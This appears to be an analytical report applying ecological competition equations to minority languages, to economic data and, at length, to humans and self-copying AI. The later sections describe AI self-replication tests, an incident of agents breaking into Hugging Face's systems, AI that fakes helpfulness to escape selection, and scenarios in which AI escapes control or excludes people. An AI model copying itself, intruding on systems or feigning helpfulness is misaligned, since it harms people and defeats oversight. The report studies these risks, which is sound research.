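The fewer speakers a language has, the more status it needs, so the equation predicts that it will hold out longest where it is most widely spoken. The Welsh Government's *Welsh language Wales census 2021* reports a different pattern. Between 2011 and 2021 the share of Welsh speakers rose in only four local authorities, all in the south-east, including Cardiff, where it rose from 11.1% to 12.2%. It fell in the stronghold of Gwynedd, and it fell most in Carmarthenshire, from 43.9% to 39.9%.

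Gaelic has a similar pattern. SPICe Spotlight's *Gaelic and Scots in Scotland* (2024) reports that the number of people with any skill in Gaelic rose from 87,000 in 2011 to 130,000 in 2022. The 2022 census counted 69,701 speakers, and according to the Scottish Government it was the first since 1971 to record a rise. But the BBC's *Gaelic schools thrive while native language declines* reports that the share of people who speak Gaelic in the Western Isles, the language's heartland, fell from 52% to 45% over the same period. Experts credited the national rise to schools that teach in Gaelic.

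Schools can create speakers in places where few people would otherwise choose to learn the language. If half of every age group left school speaking Welsh and spoke it for life, about half the population would eventually speak it, whatever its status, provided that few people moved in from elsewhere. The Welsh government is trying something similar. Welsh Government's *Miliwn a Mwy* announced a consultation on 1 December 2026, and Nation.Cymru's *Half of Year 1 pupils could be taught in Welsh by 2050* (2026) reports that the draft strategy aims for at least a million speakers and for at least half of Year 1 pupils to attend Welsh-medium schools by 2050. To reach a million by then, the number of speakers would have to grow by about 2.1% a year from 538,300 in 2021.

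The hard part will be getting people to keep speaking Welsh after they leave school. In the 2011 census, 40.3% of children aged 5 to 15 could speak it. In 2021, only 27.5% of people aged 16 to 19, who had been 6 to 9 in 2011, could. Some of these teenagers had moved to Wales since 2011, and some had probably never spoken Welsh as well as their parents reported.

Abrams and Strogatz thought policy could work by raising a language's status, and gave French in Quebec as an example. Their equation allowed stable coexistence when they extended it so that status responds to a language's decline. Like any advantage that grows as a competitor becomes rare, the extra status lets the language meet the invasion criterion. Based on the figures in the table, status would have to rise from 0.62 to 0.70 as a language fell from 17.8% of the population to 6.2%.

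### Fitting the equations to sales

For products and industries, the population is usually yearly sales, the number of users or a sum of money. Many analysts use Leslie and Gower's beetle model, with years in place of months. Dividing this year's figure by next year's turns the model into a straight-line formula:

N1/(N1 next year) = 1/λ1 + (a1/λ1)N1 + (b1/λ1)N2

Each pair of consecutive years gives one data point, and ordinary regression on these points estimates the growth factor λ1, the self-crowding term a1 and the rival's effect b1. Product 2 holds back product 1 if b1 is positive and helps it if b1 is negative. Lee, Lee and Oh applied equations of this kind to the Korean stock market in 2005, and Chiang applied them in 2012 to Taiwan's move from 200 mm to 300 mm silicon wafers.

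Wang and Hu (2026), in *Governance of Technological Transition*, applied the equations to money instead of products, using three yearly series for China from 2016 to 2023. They measured AI capital by the funds that AI companies raised, which grew from 15.4 to 213.7 billion yuan, and physical capital by investment in fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery, which grew from 37,202 to 50,971 billion. They measured labour by the average urban wage times the number of urban workers, which grew from 22,770 to 44,650 billion.

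They fitted the equations to AI capital and physical capital, and then separately to AI capital and the wage bill. The table converts their coefficients to the terms used for species, with AI capital as species 1. Monetary amounts are in billions of yuan.

| | With physical capital | With the wage bill |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth factor of AI capital when nothing limits it | 47 | 42 |
| Yearly growth factor of its partner when nothing limits it | 139 | 88 |
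| Carrying capacity of AI capital | 553 | 3,970 |
| Effect of the partner on AI capital (α12) | 0.007 | 0.086 |
| Effect of AI capital on the partner (α21) | −62 | −107 |
| Balance point of AI capital | 198 | 187 |
| Balance point of the partner | 51,506 | 44,021 |

AI capital appears to help both partners, since both values of α21 are negative, but each partner slightly slows the growth of AI capital. Wang and Hu therefore called AI capital the "prey". They attributed this pattern to policies that promote AI while protecting employment, and concluded that AI capital raises investment and wages. In the equations this is a form of stable coexistence, because each side can increase from small numbers.

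The coefficients are not believable as measurements of the Chinese economy. They imply that fixed investment would grow 139-fold in a year if nothing limited it, when it actually grew by 3% to 6%. This is probably because Wang and Hu ran the regressions without the constant term, 1/λ, and calculated it afterwards from the residuals, which made it tiny and the growth factors enormous.

The carrying capacity of AI capital is also seven times larger in one fit than in the other, although both fits use the same eight values for AI capital. Wang and Hu's 95% confidence intervals for its self-limitation in the two fits do not overlap, so at least one interval must be wrong if that limit is a property of AI capital.

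The signs of the estimated effects are hardly more reliable than their sizes. Over these eight years, fixed investment and wages rose along with nearly everything else in the Chinese economy, so a regression can make AI appear to have raised them. Seven yearly changes are far too few to separate the effect of AI from general growth. Wang and Hu also never put investment and wages in the same model, so either could account for some of the effect they attributed to AI.

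### How much a good fit shows

Wang and Hu supported their model by citing its small errors, which averaged 1.25% for physical capital. Assuming instead that investment grew by 4.9% every year from its 2016 figure gives a smaller average error, 1.1%, with one fitted number instead of six and no AI.

A better test is to forecast years that were not used in the fitting. Wang and Hu did not do this, although the source for their AI series included an estimate for 2024. Starting from the 2023 figures, their equations predict that AI capital, which grew by 25% in 2023, would fall from 213.7 billion yuan to about 209 billion in 2024 and eventually settle below 200 billion.

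The equations fit so easily partly because the interaction coefficients can take either sign. Two positive coefficients mean competition, two negative ones mean mutual help, and one of each means predation. Some combination is available whatever the two series do, so a close fit cannot show that the two languages or technologies interact at all. When biologists put two beetle species in a vial, they at least know that the species interact, because the beetles eat each other's eggs.

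Parameters can also change during the period the data cover. Suppose two products have carrying capacities of 100 and 80, and each has a competition coefficient of 0.9 on the other. Product 1 excludes product 2, because 80 is less than 0.9 × 100. If a price cut then raises the carrying capacity of product 2 to 130, product 2 excludes product 1, because 100 is less than 0.9 × 130. A single set of parameters fitted to the whole period would not describe the market either before or after the price cut.

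Laws can have the same effect. Quebec made French its only official language in 1977. Yang and colleagues found no difference in prestige between French and English in Montreal from 1996 to 2016, whereas English had higher prestige in Canada as a whole. Mira and Paredes ended their data at 1978 for a similar reason.

The 2021 census provides a small test of the language model on new data. Using Isern and Fort's fitted values for Wales and starting from the 19.0% of people who could speak Welsh in 2011, the model predicts 17.1% for 2021. The census recorded 17.8%, so the model missed by 0.7 points, compared with 1.2 points for assuming no change. The model would have done badly a generation earlier, because with constant status it predicts only decline, and the number of Welsh speakers rose between 1981 and 2001.

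Even the one success is doubtful, because most of the fall in Welsh speakers between 2011 and 2021 was among children, whose parents or guardians usually answered for them, during a pandemic that had closed schools. Over the same period, the share of pupils taught Welsh as a first language rose slightly, from 19.8% to 21.7%. Llais, a health and care body in Wales, estimates that 27% of the whole population, or 828,000 people, speak Welsh. This is far higher than the census figure, so the total depends heavily on how people are asked.

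Longer forecasts are less certain still. Brown and Wrathmall (2023), in *Geographical modelling of language decline*, fitted one model to the Welsh data in two ways, by the total decline and by its geographic pattern, and got rather different long-term predictions. *A behavioural model of minority language shift* (2021) points out that all such models may fit the data well without explaining why bilingual people choose one language over the other. A Welsh speaker may use English with a stranger only because she doesn't know that the stranger speaks Welsh, and a census of language abilities would not record that.

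## What the equations would measure for humans and self-copying AI

An AI system becomes more common when people decide to run more copies of it, much as a language spreads when people decide to speak it. An AI system might also come to make and run copies of itself that nobody asked for. Its growth would then be proportional to its own numbers, as it was for Gause's yeasts, and the competition equations might apply. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) has already derived three indicators of AI risk from ecologists' models. Before the equations can be used to predict who would win, N, K and α must be defined for people (species 1) and AI (species 2).

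### What counts as one AI

In September 2026, OpenAI had about 10,000 AI agents, all copies of a model, working at once on one mathematical problem. Whether they count as 10,000 individuals or one depends on how an individual is defined. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) defines an individual as a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a reference model, so a larger model counts as several individuals. It defines a generation as one cycle of training and release, so there are 25 to 120 AI generations per human generation.

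Other units give very different totals. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, 2026) puts the world's AI computing power at the equivalent of about 20 million of Nvidia's powerful H100 chips. According to *Economic impact of AI*, a listing of work by the research group Epoch AI, the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on leading models, or billions on efficient open models.

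Counting workers or minds is harder still. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* gives about 100,000 workers when OpenAI's computing power is divided by that of a human brain, and about 500 times as many by Epoch's own method. Shiller (2025), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, expects hundreds of millions of digital minds by 2050, with an uncertainty of several orders of magnitude.

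The choice of unit would not matter if units converted at a fixed rate. To take electricity as an example, data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA). This is a little under 2% of the world's electricity, or about what 145 million people use at the world average. The table attributes all of it to AI, which is an overestimate, and assumes for illustration that each chip runs five copies.

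| Unit of AI | Number of units (N2) | People's worth of electricity per unit (α12) | Total, α12N2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalent chip | 20 million | 7.3 | 145 million |
| Running copy | 100 million | 1.5 | 145 million |
| Gigawatt-hour a year | 485,000 | 300 | 145 million |

Counting species 2 in smaller units raises N2 and K2 and lowers α12 by the same factor, so α12K2, which the invasion criterion compares with K1, stays the same.

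But the rate of conversion is changing fast. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts the fall in energy use per AI task at tenfold a year or more. If one unit of AI is a system that does a given amount of work, its electricity use falls just as fast, and a coefficient measured in January is badly out of date by December. Electricity is therefore the better unit for competition over power, but a poor one for competition over jobs, because employers pay for work done, not for kilowatt-hours.

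### What sets the ceiling for AI

Chips, power, money and permission could each set K2. As with the nutrients plankton need, the scarcest one sets the limit. The IEA expects a shortage of the fast memory that AI chips need to last at least until the end of 2027. New data centres are waiting for grid connections. Some American developers plan to burn gas on site instead, but gas turbines are also scarce after orders rose 70% in 2025.

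Five technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expects this to grow by another 75% in 2026. The companies can no longer cover this from their own balance sheets, so the ceiling also depends on how investors feel about AI. Planning offices are struggling to keep up with applications, and many communities oppose data centres near them.

The ceiling has kept rising despite this. The IEA projects that data centres will use 950 TWh in 2030, about twice the 2025 figure, and that AI-focused data centres will triple their use over the same five years, or about 25% a year. If energy per task also keeps falling tenfold a year, the supply could support over twelve times as many simple tasks each year. In practice much of the gain goes into heavier work, since an agent can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text answer. You argues that the leading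 AI companies can keep growing quickly for a few years by taking a larger share of the world's chips, but that after that, keeping up the pace would require an economic transformation.

### What sets the ceiling for people

Birth rates have fallen furthest in many countries where food is plentiful, so human numbers may level off at K1 without any shortage. This fits Mallet's point that K is not a stock of resources. AI could lower K1 without taking anything people need, if its effects led people to have fewer children. It could also use a great deal of electricity and water without changing K1.

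The equations leave out living standards because N1 is only the number of people. One could instead define K1 as the number of people who could live at a fixed standard, such as today's average income and electricity use. Higher electricity prices or lower wages would then count as competition even if nobody died as a result. This definition and one based on survival alone can give opposite answers about whether a data centre competes with people, so anyone who quotes a value for α12 should say which definition it uses.

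### Electricity, water and land

Competition for electricity is exploitative, since a data centre harms a household only by using power the household could have had. The 7.3 in the table is still a poor estimate of α12, partly because data centres also do ordinary computing. Like the overlap formula for birds that eat the same insects, it also assumes that the shared resource is scarce, but people can build more power stations. Worldwide electricity use grew by 3% in 2025 and data centre use by 17%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. If total use keeps growing at 3%, data centres will account for only about a tenth of the increase up to 2030.

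Local effects can be much larger. Developers have proposed 140 data centres in the United Kingdom that could together need 50 gigawatts, according to IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. That is 5 gigawatts more than the whole country uses at its peak. Many of these projects will never go ahead, but new demand tends to push prices up where grids are already tight. It can push prices down where there is spare capacity, because more customers share the fixed cost of power stations and cables. So even the sign of this part of α12 varies between grids.

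AI may also save energy. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save 13 exajoules a year by 2035, about 3% of the energy that final users consume worldwide, if obstacles to adoption are removed. It also estimates that faster economic growth from AI could raise energy demand by 1% to 4% that year. The two projected effects are about the same size.

Competition for water and land is also exploitative, but the amounts are small globally. Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat. Removing the heat from 485 TWh by evaporation would take about 0.7 cubic kilometres of water a year, compared with the roughly 4,000 that people withdraw from rivers, lakes and aquifers. Power stations need cooling water as well. Solar farms generating 485 TWh a year would cover something like 5,000 square kilometres, less than a thousandth of the world's cropland. These are rough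 global estimates, and a large data centre in a dry district can still compete with residents for scarce water.

### Income from work

Employers' spending on labour is a shared resource in much the same sense. If a company pays for an AI system instead of a clerk, the clerk loses income without anyone attacking her, so this is also exploitative competition. The comparison with seeds or bacteria is loose, though, because AI can also benefit workers. It can make a worker more productive, and so worth more to an employer, and it can make the things she buys cheaper.

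heise's *AI Safety Report 2026* describes an international assessment which found that total employment may not fall, but that demand for entry-level staff in creative occupations is declining and researchers disagree about what comes next. According to Computer Weekly, the International Monetary Fund judged in January 2024 that AI will "likely worsen overall inequality" unless policymakers act to prevent it. The Chinese regressions in which AI capital seemed to raise wages are too weak to count as evidence against this.

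A single α12 leaves out most of what matters here, because AI affects people differently. The coefficient may already be large for a beginner in illustration, but it is probably negative for someone who owns shares in a chip company.

### Direct harm in both directions

Interference by AI would mean attacking people or their equipment, or shutting them out of resources. Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 test at OpenAI in which about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Harm of this kind is still far too small to show in human population figures. It deserves separate attention because a larger supply of resources would not prevent it, just as it does not stop a beetle from eating its rival's pupae.

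For now, people interfere with AI much more than AI interferes with people. Companies switch copies off and retire old models, and governments refuse permits. The IEA notes that data centres have become targets in armed conflicts. People also compete with AI by exploitation when a grid operator gives homes and hospitals priority for power.

### What AI needs from people

All these effects of people on AI are harmful and would make α21 positive, but they are tiny beside the help people give. People run the copies because they find them useful, and the big AI companies reported three times as many active users and five times as much revenue as a year earlier, according to the IEA. People also mine the metals, run the chip factories, keep the grid up and replace failed parts. Lo and Zhao stress the help people give after failures, since copies that share the same software and hardware can all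 fail together, and it is largely people who get them running again.

This is a problem for the definition of K2, which assumes a species living alone. AI living alone would stop once the power failed, so by that definition K2 is zero today. The IEA and You describe a ceiling for AI that people maintain, which would be better written as a function of N1. The ordinary equations have no such function. In them, an extra person can only use up AI's room to grow or, if α21 is negative, add a fixed amount to it.

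The effect of AI on people is harder to sign. Hundreds of millions of users would not keep coming back to something that did them no good, but their choices say nothing about neighbours who pay more for electricity. Lo and Zhao write the human growth rate as

γ + Λ(ν)[fβ₊ − (1 − f)β₋]

where γ is the rate without AI and f is the share of AI activity that serves people instead of AI's own replication. β₊ is the benefit from activity that serves people, and β₋ is the harm from the rest. The factor Λ grows with ν, the number of AI individuals per person. AI helps people on balance if f is above β₋/(β₊ + β₋). If the harm were four times the benefit, for instance, f would have to exceed 80%. Nobody has measured either quantity, and a model this simple cannot say through which channel the harm would come.

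The competition equations do not yet describe humans and self-copying AI. If AI does people more good than harm, the interaction terms have the same signs as for two species that help each other. If it does more harm than good but still needs people, the signs are those for a predator and its prey, or a parasite and its host. Strict competition would require AI that no longer benefits from people.

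### How long the dependence could last

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debate when AI might become self-sufficient. Cotra, of the AI research organisation METR, defines self-sufficient AI as AI with enough factories, mines and robots to keep increasing its own population if every human died. She thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee, who writes for Understanding AI, puts the chance at less than 10% within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he gives a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

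Cotra and Lee agree that better software alone would not be enough. Cotra thinks poor control, more than poor bodies, keeps today's humanoid robots from being useful, and software is improving fast. Lee sees obstacles in robots' hands, which still lack a human's sense of touch, and above all in repair. He recalls a simple wheeled delivery robot that seemed ready to spread everywhere six years earlier but still hasn't, probably because of maintenance and thin profits.

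The number of robots at work depends heavily on repair. Suppose factories make 10,000 humanoid robots this year and double their output every year, a pace Cotra uses as an example. In ten years they would be making about 10 million a year, and if every robot lasted, about 20 million would be at work. If each one broke down for good after a week, only about 200,000 would be working at any time.

Lee also doubts that the necessary knowledge is written down. He thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this unwritten knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that a capable enough system could learn the rest by trial and error. Both points are reasonable, but the profit motive is weaker for the thousands of minor suppliers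 that a chip factory depends on. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to fill those gaps. Lee expects specialised machines to do 95% to 99% of a job and a person to do the rest, perhaps for a long time.

She also mentions a path that skips humanoid robots, in which very capable AI designs tiny self-copying machines based on biology. Lee accepts that this is possible but thinks it could take decades.

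Cotra guesses that it now takes tens of millions of people to sustain the AI population, and she would like someone to map this properly. That is under 1% of humanity, though those workers depend in turn on farmers, doctors and teachers. AI's need for people is therefore more like a threshold than a coefficient. The whole system would fail with too few people, but another billion above the threshold would make little difference to whether AI could keep running. Cotra worries that the threshold could fall to a few thousand, so that a small group of coerced or willing helpers would be enough. Lee thinks AI directing workers through cameras and earpieces could arrive a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, but would still need far more than thousands of people.

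### Copying without help

Self-sufficiency is much harder to achieve than self-copying. A program that copies itself onto other people's computers doesn't need anyone's permission, but it still needs people to build the computers and supply the electricity.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) separately tests the abilities an AI model would need to copy itself. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these tests, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They did worst on the later stages. The tests were simplified, and AISI judged at the time that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

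More recent tests have come closer to the whole process. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that the AI company Anthropic tested freely downloadable models in a simulated network. Small models completed many of the steps but could not combine them. A larger model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Anthropic estimated that small models could match it by the end of 2026.

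Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of Rocky Linux, objected that Anthropic's software had launched the programs, that they had instructions to spread and that the target machines required no password. The experiment is therefore not evidence that a model would start copying itself unprompted or get past a well-defended computer. It does show that a freely available model can copy itself to unprotected machines when told to, and many household devices are badly secured.

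For a self-copying AI program, r and K have a clear meaning. K would be the number of insecure devices that could hold a working model between them. Anthropic expects the number of infected devices to double every few days. If that is four days, the growth rate r is 0.17 a day, whereas a human population growing at 1% a year takes 70 years to double. Owners who cleaned infected devices would have the same effect as Gause removing part of his *Paramecium* every day. With r at 0.17, cleaning 5% of infected devices daily would lower their equilibrium number by only about 30%, and eliminating the program would require cleaning about 16% a day until none were left. Anthropic's researchers thought such a program would be hard to shut down because "there's no centralized point to shut off", a remark quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026).

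### Ceilings that rise and coefficients that people set

A fixed K is among the hardest of the equations' assumptions to keep. If K rises at a rate g, a population with a larger growth rate r settles at a constant share of K, 1 − g/r. Suppose AI's electricity use would double every year without limits (r = 0.69), while its ceiling triples in five years (g = 0.22). AI's use would then settle at 68% of the ceiling and keep growing with it. Gause found K by waiting for his yeast to stop growing. Here growth would never stop, so an observer could easily conclude that there was no ceiling.

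The assumption of no evolution fails almost as badly. If AI goes through dozens of generations in the time humans take to go through one, a coefficient could change many times before the human population responded to it.

Unlike the rate at which beetles eat eggs, the coefficients for humans and AI also depend on human decisions. A regulator can make data centres pay for new power lines or use less electricity at peak hours, and the IEA recommends rules of this kind. Such rules could bring the electricity part of α12 close to zero. Ownership also affects the coefficients. Cloud companies own virtually all the computing power that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, so the cloud companies' shareholders receive much of what AI earns. If the people whose jobs AI took over held those shares, or if taxes passed part of the profit on to them, the same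 growth in AI could raise their incomes.

The systems' own aims matter most for interference. Lo and Zhao's formula represents them as the share f, which developers change, deliberately or not, each time they train a new model. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine can change f too, so no one company or government controls that part of α12.

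## Exclusion or coexistence for humans and self-copying AI

If AI systems could one day build, power and repair themselves, their carrying capacity would no longer depend on people, and the invasion criterion would apply to the two populations. With people as species 1 and AI as species 2, people persist if K1 > α12K2, where K1 is the number of people the world can support, K2 is the largest AI population it can support, and α12 is the competitive effect of one AI copy on people.

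Suppose K1 is 10 billion and α12 is 0.01, so that a hundred copies take up one person's place. People persist as long as the ceiling for AI is below a trillion copies. With a ceiling of 2 trillion, AI would take up 20 billion places and people would slowly disappear. If the human population can grow by at most 2% a year, it would shrink by about 2% a year once it was small, halving every 35 years.

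An effect of 0.01 per copy is plausible for land. If each of today's chips runs five copies, as assumed earlier, a copy uses the electricity from about 50 square metres of solar farm. About 2,000 square metres of cropland feed one person. If the panels stood on cropland, α12 would be 0.025, and it would fall to 0.01 once a copy needed only 20 square metres. It takes a little over 13 doublings to go from 100 million copies to a trillion. People might therefore not survive even if each copy has a small effect, because the number of copies can be very large.

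### How the regime changes as the ceiling rises

AI can increase from small numbers if K2 exceeds α21K1, where α21 is the number of AI copies that one person displaces. The table keeps K1 at 10 billion and raises K2, the ceiling for AI, under two invented sets of coefficients.

| Ceiling for AI (K2) | Mild competition (α12 = 0.01, α21 = 5) | Severe competition (α12 = 0.1, α21 = 20) |
|---|---|---|
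| 40 billion copies | People exclude AI | People exclude AI |
| 80 billion | Stable coexistence | People exclude AI |
| 150 billion | Stable coexistence | Founder control |
| 300 billion | Stable coexistence | AI excludes people |
| 2 trillion | AI excludes people | AI excludes people |

Under severe competition, people's head start would protect them if the ceiling on AI copies were 150 billion, but not if it were 300 billion. Founder control requires competitors to harm each other directly, as Park's beetles did. Here, that could mean attacks on data centres and on the systems people depend on.

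Coexistence can still greatly reduce the human population. Under mild competition and a ceiling of 300 billion copies, about 7.4 billion people would live beside 263 billion copies. With a ceiling of 900 billion, only about 1 billion people would remain, although they would still meet the invasion criterion.

The outcome depends largely on what stops the growth of AI first. If a shortage of chips stops it at 300 billion copies, people keep most of their places, because nobody needs an AI chip to stay alive. If chip factories keep expanding until land or energy runs short, the same resources limit both AI and people. In the plankton models, the species that can live on the least of a single scarce nutrient wins, whereas in a market, land and energy go to whoever pays most.

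### The argument for exclusion

The case that AI would exclude people has four premises.

1. Copies multiply until something that people also need runs short.
2. The ceiling for AI keeps rising, because each generation finds new energy and materials or makes better use of the old.
3. People have no refuge, meaning a place or resource that AI leaves alone.
4. People lose control of the coefficients, which they now influence through laws, prices and the design of AI systems.

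If all four are true, α12K2 eventually exceeds K1.

Hendrycks (2023) gave an early version of this argument, based on selection, in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) restates it, arguing that AI systems will be fitter than people, that companies will build many that compete with one another, and that selection will spread the traits that expand AI's influence at people's expense. The paper calls such traits selfish even when the AI has no selfish intent. For example, an AI system that helps engineers build a smarter but less understandable successor reduces human control, whatever its aims.

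Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that growing reliance on AI could gradually erode human influence even without a takeover. Raymond Douglas, a co-author quoted in *The Slow Way*, expects that with capable enough AI "there won't be anything that only humans can do".

Bardi (2026), in *The Limits to AIs*, an essay he wrote with the AI model Claude, applies Gause's principle to humans and AI. He argues that competition needs only things that copy themselves, vary and persist at different rates, and that model weights and training methods already do so. He expects AI to run on solar power, which would compete with farming for land, and warns that "Humans risk being paneled out". As a precedent, he cites the disappearance of every human species but ours. At least five existed 50,000 years ago, and he thinks our ancestors crowded out the others without deliberately exterminating them.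 The precedent is weak for AI, because those species needed the same food and shelter as our ancestors, whereas AI runs on electricity.

### Whether copies would multiply

Companies now run as many copies of an AI as customers will pay for, so demand can stop the growth of AI long before land or power runs short. Copies that nobody asked for have to make new copies to replace those that are lost. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) models a population of agents that grows by gaining access to computing power and shrinks when owners detect the agents or shut them down.

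If the agents work alone, the population grows only if each agent is capable enough. If they work together, larger groups succeed more often, so a population below a critical size shrinks and one above it grows, even if their agents are equally capable. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Allee, who reported with Bowen in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone.

The starting number matters here, as it does in founder control, but the cause is cooperation within one population. A small outbreak of self-copying AI might therefore die out by itself, and a safety test on a few agents cannot show that a large number would be safe. Crawley and Tanaka assume that computing power does not run short, so their model describes how growth starts but not where it would end.

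### Separate resources and separate places

One objection to the argument for exclusion is that AI and people need different things. The Sahara covers about 9 million square kilometres, enough to run 180 billion copies on solar power at 50 square metres each. It produces very little of the world's food, so the land part of α12 is almost zero for a copy running there.

Bardi concludes that people and AI will coexist, because the best places for AI are bad places for people. He compares the boundary between them to a treeline. Trees shade out grass wherever they can grow, but grass survives at elevations too high for trees. Solar panels do best in deserts and poorly in wet tropical forests, monsoon regions and latitudes above about 60 degrees. He estimates that 30 to 40% of ice-free land is poor for panels but decent for people.

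*Chthamalus* barnacles keep the top of the shore because *Balanus* can't survive there, but solar panels do work in cloudy places, so the comparison fails at an important point. A panel in Scotland produces about 40% as much electricity as one in the Sahara, so panels in Scotland could still be worth building after the Sahara was full. Bardi accepts that AI could cover the poorer land too, but argues that it would move to space first. Sunlight above the atmosphere delivers 1,360 watts per square metre without interruption, against an average of about 200 at the best sites on Earth. The Moon and asteroids could supply many of the minerals.

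Space would give AI a very large resource that people do not use. But a population that can grow in two places normally grows in both, so moving into space would reduce AI's demand for land on Earth only if building in orbit became cheaper than building on Earth. Bardi also expects people to do rather badly in their own territory. AI would mine whatever minerals remain, and people would probably have to live with less technology and in smaller numbers. In the equations' terms, people would persist because K2, the carrying capacity for AI, is low where they live, but K1, their own carrying capacity, would have fallen as well.

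People could also change what they live on, as the green anoles did when they moved up the trees. For example, people could raise K1 by growing food in ways that need less land. The change would have to happen faster than AI's carrying capacity rises.

### Trade, wages and land

Unlike two species of beetle, people and AI systems can trade. David Ricardo showed in 1817 that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. The better producer cannot do everything at once, so it gains by doing what it does best and buying the rest. On this view, people would always find work to sell, however capable AI became.

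Economists who doubt that this would protect people accept Ricardo's reasoning but point out that it does not determine how high the wage will be. Suppose an AI system needs six minutes on a chip to do a bookkeeper's daily work as well as she does. If an hour on a chip costs $2, replacing her costs 20 cents a day, and no employer has a reason to pay her more. If chips are so scarce that an hour costs $500, because drug companies have a more valuable use for them, replacing her costs $50 a day and she can earn up to that amount.

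Whether wages stay above subsistence therefore depends largely on whether chips stay scarce. Optimists expect people to keep finding valuable new uses for chips, which would keep the price up. Pessimists expect factories to build more chips until the price falls to the cost of making and powering one, and expect better software to cut the six minutes to one. The disagreement is partly about how fast K2 rises, so an appeal to trade is not enough to refute the argument for exclusion. Some jobs may survive because customers want a person to do them, but only if customers have money to spend.

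Prices matter as much as wages. AI may make many goods much cheaper, so a low wage could still buy a lot. But the supply of land is harder to increase. If a person needs 2,000 square metres of cropland and each AI copy needs 20 square metres to run, the person is bidding against 100 copies for the same land. If each copy earned 10 cents a day after its other costs, together they could offer $10 a day for the land, which is more than many people earn.

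Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future* argues that competition keeps most organisms close to the edge of survival, and that AI could return people to that condition. Organisms usually end up there because their numbers rise until food runs short. Even if human numbers never rise that far, AI copies that keep multiplying could create a shortage by themselves.

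Property is a better safeguard than wages. A farmer who owns her field can refuse to sell it, and someone who owns shares in an AI company can live on the dividends. Many people own neither, so a society that relied on property would have to spread it much more widely or tax its owners. It would also need courts and governments that keep enforcing people's claims.

### Who chooses what to copy

People still decide which models to train and how many copies to run, so they could favour systems that benefit them, much as a farmer breeds calmer cattle. Bardi agrees that selection among AI systems now works through human choices, but argues that human influence is weakening as companies use AI to write training data, grade other models and call on further AI systems.

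In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Are humans becoming obsolete?*, David Duvenaud, another of Kulveit's co-authors, worries that people could lose their institutions and their influence over the future as well as their jobs. He thinks people can still prevent this by acting together. One company's good intentions are not enough, because a company that slows down alone may lose its customers to a rival.

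Lo and Zhao examined whether people could select for helpful AI if they tried. They compared four kinds of AI: one that serves people, one that ignores them, one that spends resources to look helpful, and one that spends more to copy itself out of human reach. People cut the copying of any system they judge unhelpful, and they misjudge 10% of systems. With the values Lo and Zhao chose, the helpful kind spreads fastest only if the penalty removes between 12% and 56% of a system's copies. Under a weaker penalty, the kind that ignores people spreads fastest. Under a stronger one, the kind that only looks helpful does, because people sometimes punish helpful systems by mistake but never catch the ones that fake it.

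Control would also have to last. If serving people reduces a system's growth by 5% in each of 50 AI generations, and people stop rewarding that service, the ratio of helpful systems to others falls to about 8% of its former value within one human generation.

People may not keep the ability to control AI either. Lo and Zhao suppose that remaining able to live without AI reduces a person's reproductive success, but that only people with this ability reproduce when AI fails. If the reduction is 30% and AI fails in one human generation in ten, selection favours a population in which only a third of people can live without AI. More reliable AI would therefore leave fewer people able to restrain it.

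### When dependence protects people

The English writer Samuel Butler suggested in 1863 that machines would treat people kindly because the machines would depend on them. Lo and Zhao built their main model to find out when that would be true.

In the model, a failure affects every copy in one family of AI systems at once. Between failures, a copy can use all its earnings to make more copies, or give up part of them to serve people. After a failure, the copies need repair, and people prefer to repair those that served them. Serving people is therefore a kind of insurance, and the family with the highest long-run growth often includes both copies that serve people and copies that do not.

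If people always repair the right copies and provide no other reward, the share of AI activity that selection devotes to serving people is

p/c − (1 − p)h

where p is the chance of a failure in each AI generation, c is the part of its earnings that a copy gives up to serve people, and h is AI's capacity to repair itself divided by people's capacity to repair it. If the result is negative, the share is zero, and it cannot exceed 100%.

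For people to survive, the share of AI activity that serves them must be large enough for the benefits of AI to outweigh the harm. If serving people helps them twice as much as other AI activity hurts them, and the influence of AI has no upper limit, the required share is one third. The table, calculated for this report, assumes a failure every 20 AI generations on average and a cost of 10%.

| AI's self-repair relative to human repair (h) | Share of AI activity that serves people | More than one third? |
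|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | Yes |
| 0.1 | 41% | Yes |
| 0.2 | 31% | No |
| 0.4 | 12% | No |
| 0.6 | 0% | No |

In this example, AI becomes dangerous to people once it can do about 18% as much repair as they can, long before it is self-sufficient. At h = 0.2 and 0.4, selection still favours some service to people, but too little to keep them alive. In those cases, people disappear if AI can also outgrow them without their help.

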